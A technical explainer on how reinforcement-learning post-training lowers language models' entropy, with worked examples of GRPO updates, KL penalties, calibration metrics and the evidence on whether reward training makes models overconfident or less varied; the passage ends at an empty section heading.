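# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning and how language models express uncertainty

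## What post-training changes and where a model's uncertainty shows

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Reinforcement learning can train it further by scoring its answers with a reward function and adjusting the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. This often causes entropy collapse, in which probability that was spread over many continuations concentrates on a few, and the model gives nearly identical answers each time it is asked the same question. Engineers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University encountered this while training a model on competition mathematics. Their paper, *DAPO* (2025), describes it as an obstacle to learning because a model that keeps producing one solution explores few others.

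The change also matters to people who use these models. Probabilities are one place where a model's uncertainty can show. If training concentrates them on fewer outputs, the model may become overconfident, express less uncertainty in its answers, and leave out views that only a minority of people hold. Whether any of this happens depends on what training changes and where one looks for the uncertainty.

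### Next-token probabilities, sampling and temperature

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text "The capital of Australia is", the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and T = 1 leaves the network's distribution unchanged. In an invented example used in the rest of this discussion, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.7 at T = 1, "Sydney" 0.2 and "Melbourne" 0.1. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

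Changing the temperature amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5 the three cities get 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02; at T = 2 they get 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. When T is near zero, the program picks "Canberra" every time. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) points out that sampling from the full distribution can produce degenerate text even at T = 1, because it occasionally picks one of the many very improbable tokens. A common fix is top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches p. With p = 0.7, only "Canberra" remains in the example, so a thousand samples would all be the same. Unlike training, neither setting alters the network.

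### From base model to reward training

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

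Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but now on instructions paired with good answers, and the loss is computed only on the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, the standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT used about 10,000 examples for SFT, about 100,000 prompts for the reward model, and another 100,000 or so for reinforcement learning.

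Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *DAPO* uses a reward of +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. Under this rule, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a solid derivation, and how confidently the model states its answer makes no difference.

Recipes have since grown more complicated. Tülu 3 used roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 RLVR prompts. DeepSeek R1's recipe used large-scale RLVR near the start, followed by more SFT on about 800,000 samples and a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards. Some 2026 recipes, including Kimi K3's, train several specialist models separately and then distil them into one. Many recipes also include direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without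 a separate reward model. Lambert does not count DPO as reinforcement learning.

Comparing a base model with its final release measures the combined effect of every training stage, so a change that looks like the result of reinforcement learning may have come from SFT or DPO. A few open releases allow a finer comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published separate checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final RLVR stage. It also uses a version of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT, which isolates the effect of reinforcement learning about as well as anyone outside the large laboratories can.

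### The GRPO objective

Much of the research on entropy collapse uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in its role of choosing tokens. For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of G answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO*), and each answer i receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is its reward relative to the group:

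Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and get a reward of +1, and the other 12 are wrong and get −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In this outcome-based form, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an "I think" inside a right answer gets the same advantage as the answer itself.

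The algorithm then adjusts the network to maximise an objective. With its optional parts included, it reads:

J = average over tokens of min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A ) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α·H(π)

Here r, the probability ratio, is the probability that the updated network π gives a token divided by the probability the token had when the model wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1. Multiplying it by the advantage makes tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from bad answers less likely.

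The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability. With both limits at 0.2, a token that starts at 0.30 gets no further upward push once it reaches 0.36, and no further downward push once it reaches 0.24. Lambert shows that the push vanishes only when a token has passed the limit in the direction its advantage favours. A token that has drifted the wrong way still gets the full correction. The original algorithm used a single ε for both limits. *DAPO* separated them to raise only the upper one, a change known as clip-higher.

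The term with β is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DAPO* dropped the term, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The term with α is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out. It is an addition to GRPO. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested several values of α, including a negative one that speeds up the collapse.

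### Measuring the spread: entropy

Shannon entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the three cities at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.80 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. If training moved the probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum would fall to about 0.11 nats. The exponential of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same spread, which is about 2.2 for the first set of probabilities and 1.1 for the second.

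Papers report entropy on different scales, so the same distribution can have quite different values. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) uses logarithms to base 2, which turns 0.80 nats into 1.16 bits. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) divides by the largest possible entropy, which turns the same 0.80 nats into 0.73.

Policy entropy, the quantity in the entropy bonus, is the average of H over the tokens of the model's own responses. In entropy collapse, that average falls to a very low level during training. Answer-level entropy measures the spread of final answers over repeated samples, regardless of wording. A model that replies "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" on three tries has some policy entropy but no answer-level entropy. Policy entropy can also be low when answer-level entropy is high. Suppose one early token in a 1,000-token solution is equally likely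 to start either of two methods that lead to different results, and every other token is certain. Policy entropy is then below 0.001 nats, but answer-level entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Entropy doesn't depend on whether a model's answers are correct. If a model asked for the capital of Australia puts 0.98 on "Sydney", swapping its probabilities for "Sydney" and "Canberra" would make it favor the right answer but leave the entropy unchanged. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Because this is a property of many answers together, a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

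The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compute it in the standard way. They sort answers into ten groups by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and five with 50%, and three of each five are right. The model is overconfident by 30 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

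ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so the overconfident and underconfident groups both add to it. To isolate overconfidence, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report a version that counts only groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, which would be 0.15 here. They also warn that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, with no change in how the model expresses uncertainty.

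Confidence can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If the model had given all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't show which four answers were wrong. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The ten answers score 0.5 in both versions.

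### Four places where uncertainty can show

Studies of overconfidence differ in where they measure a model's confidence. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia.

The most direct source is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as 0.7 for "Canberra". When an answer has several tokens, researchers must choose how to combine their probabilities. Ma and colleagues multiply them, while Tao and colleagues take the geometric mean, which cancels the effect of length. For ten tokens at 0.9 each, the product is 0.35 and the geometric mean is 0.9. The text before the answer matters even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, holding each answer fixed and varying only the context in which they read its probability. After the bare question, the score averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy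 in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had produced the answer, along with a request for a confidence figure, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. A claim that a model's token probabilities are overconfident therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt.

Disagreement between samples also shows a model's uncertainty, and measuring it requires only the model's answers. If asked the question twenty times, a model might answer Canberra fourteen times, Sydney four times and Melbourne twice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines a model's confidence in a claim as one minus the share of samples that contradict it, which gives 0.7 for Canberra. For a one-word answer at T = 1, this estimates the token probability. The two can differ when a model reasons at length before answering. Once a chain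 of reasoning has concluded that the answer is Sydney, the token "Sydney" may have a probability close to 1, even though "Canberra" has an equally high probability in other runs that reach that answer.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, and it may write "Canberra. Confidence: 95%". The model generates that figure as tokens, like any other text, and the network's design doesn't tie it to the 0.7. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge. Kim and Kang found some support for this. When they supplied the answer themselves and let the model write only the probability, the figure barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

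The last signal is the wording around the answer. "I think it's Canberra" contains a hedge, and "It's definitely Canberra" contains its opposite, a strengthener. Most users see only this kind of signal, and it is the hardest to measure because someone has to turn phrases into numbers. Wang and Zhang list three ways to do this, each of which introduces its own errors. People can assign a value to each phrase, researchers can fit a mapping on a small set of graded answers, or another language model can judge how confident the passage sounds.

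A model can be uncertain in one of these places and certain in another. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives an example from small base models. GPT-2 XL's perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to the model) was 2.5 to 3.9 times as high for invented or partly invented history as for real history, but its answers showed no matching rise in hedging. English models of this kind hedged about 4% of the time whether or not the topic was familiar, much as web text does. These models had never undergone reinforcement learning, so it cannot be the only reason models fail to express doubt.

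A model's wording can also suggest less confidence than its samples do. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 answered a common-sense question about how to bring on a sneeze. Its samples agreed and were correct, but the wording included "I think" and "not completely confident", so the confidence score based on its language was far lower than the one based on its samples.

How common each mismatch is remains unclear, partly because the counts depend on the cutoff researchers choose. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 831 items using a cutoff of 0.5 and found 90 with low stated and high behavioural confidence, against 9 with the reverse. This imbalance is weak evidence that models understate their confidence, because in eight of nine experimental conditions the adjusted stated confidence never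 rose above 0.5, so hardly any item could fall in the second group. The plain difference between the two signals averaged only −0.006.

An apparent calibration gap can also come from comparing numbers on different scales. *Confident but Conflicted* defines the gap as the model's stated confidence minus an entropy-based certainty. In the three-cities example, that certainty is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. A model that accurately reports its 70% probability for Canberra would therefore show a gap of 0.43, because 0.27 is not a probability. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure of how well their wording tracks agreement between samples, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores suggest a weak link between wording and agreement.

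### The chain of four premises

The worry that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident, less open about doubt and less varied in opinion rests on four claims.

1. Reinforcement learning lowers a model's entropy. The claim concerns reinforcement learning in particular, so the effects of SFT and DPO have to come out of the comparison.

2. Lower entropy makes answer probabilities overconfident. This does not follow from the definitions. A model that moves from 0.7 to 0.98 on its answers stays well calibrated if its accuracy rises to 98% as well. The claim needs probabilities to rise further than accuracy does, and it needs the fall in entropy to be the cause.

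3. That overconfidence carries over into what the model writes about its own certainty, both in stated numbers and in hedges. Here the claim needs a link between the probability of "Canberra" and the probability of tokens such as "95%" or "perhaps".

4. The same narrowing suppresses minority views. This claim branches off from the first and needs neither of the two between. It concerns questions on which people differ and no answer key exists. If 30% of a population holds an opinion and a model voices it in 1% of its samples, the opinion has all but vanished from the output, however well calibrated the model is on matters of fact.

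## Why reinforcement learning lowers a model's entropy

Experiments directly support the first of the four claims, that reinforcement learning itself lowers entropy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using maths and coding problems that a program could check. SFT and DPO therefore cannot explain the fall in entropy. By default, the training used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In all these experiments, policy entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling to near zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off.

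Most of the drop in entropy and the gain in accuracy came early in training. Averaged over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the drop and 76% of the gain came in the first 200 steps, and 94% and 93% came in the first 800.

### An equation for entropy and accuracy

When Cui and colleagues plotted accuracy R against policy entropy H, a curve with only two fitted coefficients matched each run:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

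In the equation, accuracy falls linearly as exp(H), the number of equally likely options that would have entropy H, increases. With invented coefficients of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a model with an entropy of 0.80 nats would score about 25%, and one with 0.11 nats about 48%. The score would reach its maximum of b − a, or 50%, at zero entropy, because entropy can't fall any further.

For the Qwen2.5 models, the team fitted a and b on the first 36 training steps and used the curve to predict the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for the same model and data, which suggests that a and b depend more on the model and data than on the algorithm.

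The equation describes runs without any intervention to keep entropy up, and Cui and colleagues doubt that it is universal, since other groups had seen different patterns with other starting models or with data from outside the model. The fit also doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both change as training proceeds, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth curve either way.

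### One update, step by step

A short calculation shows when an update lowers entropy. Suppose an update changes each token's logit by a small amount Δzᵢ. Under the softmax function, what matters is how a token's change compares with the average change Δz̄, weighted by probability:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ·(Δzᵢ − Δz̄)

Putting this into the formula for entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δpᵢ ln pᵢ = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

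(The derivative's second term, −Σ Δpᵢ, is zero because the probabilities still sum to one.) When the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

The reward affects entropy through Δz. In the basic policy-gradient method, the average update to a token's logit is η·pᵢ·Aᵢ, where η is the learning rate and Aᵢ is the token's advantage. In the three-city example, a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for the others gives an average reward of 0.7. This example leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would only change the size of the step.

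| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Advantage | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Logit change (η = 1) | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Probability after | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Entropy falls from 0.802 to 0.700 nats. The covariance is 0.099, so the approximation predicts nearly all of the fall of 0.102.

Suppose the model is instead asked which of these cities hosted the 1956 Olympics, and it starts with the same probabilities. The right answer is Melbourne, its least likely option. The same calculation gives logit changes of −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09, and entropy rises to 0.834 nats. But if training continues until "Melbourne" is the most likely token, further updates lower entropy, as they did for "Canberra".

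Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises it. Whether entropy falls overall depends on which cases are more common. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts, where the responses the model finds likely are more reliably right, so entropy falls fastest on those prompts. A few tokens account for a large share of the effect. At the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%, so the team's remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act only on such high-covariance tokens.

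Later tests of the covariance result appear to disagree. Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance between log-probability and advantage in five training set-ups and found only weak correlations with the change in entropy. They suspect the optimiser is responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas language models are usually trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found that the covariance gave the right direction of change in 95.5% of the intervals between checkpoints, excluding failed training. Their formula uses the change in the logits, for which Jin and colleagues used the advantage as a proxy. The two findings are compatible if the change in the logits predicts the change in entropy well but the advantage is a poor proxy. The results may also differ because the direction of a change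 is easier to predict than its size.

### What speeds up the collapse

Jin and colleagues also looked for the conditions that make entropy fall further. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, on about 17,000 competition problems. The table shows some of their results. Average accuracy is taken over 64 samples per question on five maths benchmarks. Coverage, often called pass@64, is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 64 samples.

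| Training | Final policy entropy (nats) | Average accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| 4 updates, advantages ≥ 0 only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| 4 updates, advantages ≤ 0 only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| 1 update, 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1 | 69.6 |
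| 4 updates, adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |

Entropy differed most between training on positive and negative advantages. Training only on tokens with an advantage of zero or higher produced the lowest entropy of all, while training only on those at zero or below more than doubled entropy from its starting value. In Jin and colleagues' explanation, a positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the others. Likely tokens are sampled more often, so these updates mostly make them even likelier. A negative advantage takes probability from the sampled token and spreads it over the rest.

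This explanation is incomplete. In the Canberra example, samples of "Canberra" have positive advantages and samples of the two wrong cities have negative ones. Averaged over all possible samples, both groups push the probabilities in the same direction, and the negative advantages account for 70% of the fall in entropy. Yu and colleagues also note that pushing down unlikely tokens can sharpen a distribution. The contrast that Jin and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from effects that the average leaves out, such as those of small groups of samples and repeated updates on the same batch.

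Repeated updates have a large effect on entropy. GRPO commonly splits a batch of answers into several parts and updates the network after each. From the second update on, the updates are "off-policy", meaning that the network is learning from answers written by a slightly older version of itself. Going from one update per batch to four cut final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 nats. Some of that drop may come from extra training, since four updates per batch also means four times as many gradient steps. Off-policy updates don't always lower entropy, either. With a higher upper clipping limit, entropy rose during training, and extra updates made it rise faster.

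The variety of the training problems also matters, though the evidence is less clear. Jin and colleagues grouped problems by similarity, built small training sets from the largest groups, and compared them with random sets of the same size. The sets of similar problems led to lower entropy at four of five sizes, but the differences were small. With 616 problems, for example, entropy was 0.024 nats for the similar set and 0.029 for the random one. The number of problems had a much bigger effect, since training on the full set ended at 0.118 nats. Spreading probability over alternative responses is less useful when a model trains on the same few hundred problems repeatedly.

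### When several answers are right

A model can maximise a correctness reward without settling on one response. Suppose a maths problem has an algebraic solution and a geometric one, and a model writes the first with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.2 and a wrong solution otherwise. Both right solutions earn a reward of 1, so the expected reward is the total probability of being right, which here is 0.7. The expected reward reaches its maximum when the model never writes a wrong solution, however it splits its probability between the two right ones. An even split has an entropy over solutions of 0.69 nats and always choosing algebra has an entropy of zero, but the expected reward is the same.

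When there are two or more correct responses, infinitely many solutions maximise expected reward, including ones that spread probability across several correct responses. Jin and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but Ma and colleagues do. They state in Proposition 4.1 that, without explicit entropy regularisation, any optimal solution puts probability 1 on a single correct response. Their proof notes that expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and that a linear function over the set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has all the probability. The theorem they use guarantees that some corner is optimal, but it doesn't rule out other optima.

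Training can narrow the model's choice among right solutions even though they all earn the same reward. Both right solutions in the example have an advantage of 0.3, but the policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage by the probability, so the algebraic solution's logit rises by 0.15 and the geometric one's by only 0.06. The algebraic solution goes from 2.5 times as likely as the geometric one to 2.7 times as likely. The natural policy gradient, a variant whose logit change is η·A without the factor of probability, would leave the ratio unchanged. Chance adds to the narrowing, because a right solution with a probability of 1% is missing from a group of 16 samples about 85% of the time, and the update then favours the right solutions that were sampled. Ma and colleagues' proposition is therefore more accurate about where training tends to lead than about what the objective requires.

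A KL penalty settles which optimum is best. For a whole response y with reward R(y), the objective becomes

J = E[R(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, treat the common RLVR algorithms as variants of this objective, though their β is the inverse of the one here. To find the optimum, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

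J = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is fixed. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the only optimum. π\* gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

With β = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4, for a right solution and 1 for a wrong one. The probabilities in the example go from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the wrong solution's probability falls almost to zero and the other two end at 0.71 and 0.29. The algebra solution stays 2.5 times as likely as the geometry solution in both cases. At the optimum, a weak penalty thus lets the model put almost all its probability on right solutions but preserves the reference model's mix of them. Training may stop well short of that optimum,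 and many runs, including most of those by Cui and colleagues, have no such penalty.

### Tokens and final answers

A policy with low entropy per token can still produce varied responses, because a response's total entropy is the sum of the entropies at each step. At 0.018 nats per token, the figure for GRPO with four updates, a 1,000-token response would have a total entropy of 18 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 66 million equally likely responses. Many of those responses might still give the same final answer.

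Wu and colleagues compared token-level and answer-level entropy by drawing 32 responses per question on maths benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. They counted an unfinished response as an answer of its own. Answer-level entropy fell in every comparison of models and benchmarks, but token-level entropy did not.

Token-level and answer-level entropy moved in opposite directions most clearly in two models. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that went through unusually long reinforcement learning, token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats per token while answer-level entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. In DAPO-32B, token-level entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer-level entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61, roughly from the equivalent of five equally likely answers to fewer than two. Its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%. Three other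 models, two called AceReason and one called Skywork, became less varied at both levels. Models with the same starting point can also rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Skywork's 7B model had lower token-level entropy than AceReason's (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer-level entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

ProRL and DAPO-32B both change the clipping rule to prevent entropy collapse, and ProRL adds a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. These safeguards may well explain why token-level entropy held up. The final answers still became more concentrated, although on questions with one right answer this would normally happen as a model became more accurate. Reinforcement learning therefore lowers the entropy of answers more consistently than that of tokens, which some recipes can raise.

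### Whether the collapse harms performance

The equation that Cui and colleagues fitted suggests that a model can't improve further once its entropy reaches zero. *DAPO* also treats the collapse as an obstacle to learning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and that models tend to check or correct themselves when it is high. The paper therefore proposes adding an entropy term to the advantage to encourage longer and deeper reasoning.

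Jin and colleagues tested both ideas. They kept entropy near its starting level with an entropy bonus whose strength adjusts during training. Average maths accuracy reached 45.4%, against 45.0% for ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates, so the model didn't have to lose entropy to improve. Adding the entropy term to the advantage gave an accuracy of 45.5%, among the best in the study, even though final entropy was 0.017 nats, slightly lower than under ordinary GRPO. Final entropy also differed by a factor of 60 between the run that used only positive advantages and the run that used only negative ones, but their maths accuracies differed by only 0.4 percentage points.

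The relationship between entropy and performance depended on the task. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark outside the training domain, ordinary GRPO scored 12.4% and the run with the adaptive bonus, which kept entropy up, scored 6.3%. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on that benchmark, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on the five maths sets.

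Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six reinforcement-learning objectives. One, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of competition questions. The objectives ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy, and the most accurate one changed with model size and benchmark. Yu and colleagues call global entropy an ambiguous diagnostic. They used only one random seed per objective, so small differences between objectives mean little, but GTPO's results show that a model can have near-zero entropy and still be usefully accurate.

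Their explanation starts from an exact decomposition. If p is the probability of success, the entropy over whole responses is

H(response) = H(success or failure) + p·H(response, given success) + (1 − p)·H(response, given failure)

In the example with two right solutions, total entropy is 1.03 nats, of which 0.61 comes from uncertainty about success and 0.42 from the choice between algebra and geometry. Removing the wrong solution while keeping the other two in proportion lowers the total to 0.60. Moving all of geometry's probability to algebra while leaving the probability of error unchanged lowers it to 0.61. Total entropy alone therefore barely distinguishes a model that has stopped making mistakes from one that has lost a valid method without becoming more accurate.

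Reinforcement learning seems both to make failures rarer and to narrow the range of valid strategies a model uses. Yu and colleagues found higher token-level entropy in failed answers than in successful ones in all 12 final models they compared, so average entropy would tend to fall as failures become rarer. They also sorted correct solutions by strategy and found that every trained model they could assess had lost some variety.

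Accuracy on a single attempt can hide that loss, so many studies also measure what a model can solve in many attempts. Wu and colleagues gave models the same number of attempts before and after reinforcement learning, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On a leg-counting task, the first version of ProRL got 28% right in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, it reached only 30%, while the starting model reached 40%.

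Reinforcement learning seems to be at least partly responsible for narrowing the range of questions a model can solve, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data had a different effect. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of maths problems, once with SFT and once with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. SFT maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve given many attempts on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model solved 41% of the questions in one attempt and the SFT model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 67%, the original model 63% and the DAPO model 55%.

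It is less certain whether higher policy entropy would prevent such losses. In Jin and colleagues' maths results, coverage and entropy both fell as the number of updates rose, and the two were positively correlated across runs on all five benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was negative on four of the five.

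## Why base models are calibrated and reward-trained models often are not

A calibrated model stays calibrated as its entropy falls if its accuracy rises to match. Whether accuracy rises enough depends partly on what the training objective favours when the evidence is mixed, which differs between base training and reward training.

### Log loss and a right-or-wrong reward

Suppose a model is given many questions, each with two possible answers, A and B, and A is right for 60% of the questions. The model can't tell the questions apart, so it gives A the same probability q every time.

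Base training minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the right answer follows each question, the average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The derivative, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

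Reinforcement learning instead draws one answer and pays, say, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is

R(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is a straight line that peaks at q = 1. Paying −1 for wrong answers changes the numbers but not the best q.

| Probability given to A | Average log loss (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
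| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.580 |
| 0.98 | 1.577 | 0.596 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.600 |

During training, the push on A's log-odds under log loss is 0.6 − q, which turns negative once q passes 60%. Under the reward, the push is 0.2·q(1 − q), which weakens as q approaches 100% but never turns negative. If A were right for only 51% of the questions, the factor of 0.2 would shrink to 0.02, so q would rise more slowly but still approach 100%. At 100%, the model's overconfidence equals its error rate, which is 40 percentage points when A is right for 60% of the questions and 49 when A is right for 51%.

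Real training may stop well before that point, and a KL penalty can keep the model closer to the reference model. A's average reward exceeds B's by 0.2, so at the penalised optimum the odds on A are exp(0.2/β) times those of the reference model, where β is the penalty's weight. If the reference model gives A a probability of 60%, a β of 0.5 raises it to only 69%, but the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath* raises it to 99.6%.

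*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the same argument for GRPO and for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO adapts. It argues that repeated updates turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty.

### Early comparisons

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They took the probability a model gave each option's letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. But calibration became much worse when the team replaced one option with "none of the above", because even the largest model gave that option too little probability.

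In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also found that models trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated. This didn't surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature adjustment largely repaired calibration on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence, but that their confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

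The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training with PPO. A change in ability probably doesn't explain the rise, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams. The calibration curves include the probabilities of all four options, so 0.074 isn't directly comparable with an ECE based only on the chosen answer. OpenAI also disclosed almost nothing about the training, so we can't tie the change to a particular stage.

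### Measuring the calibration of meanings

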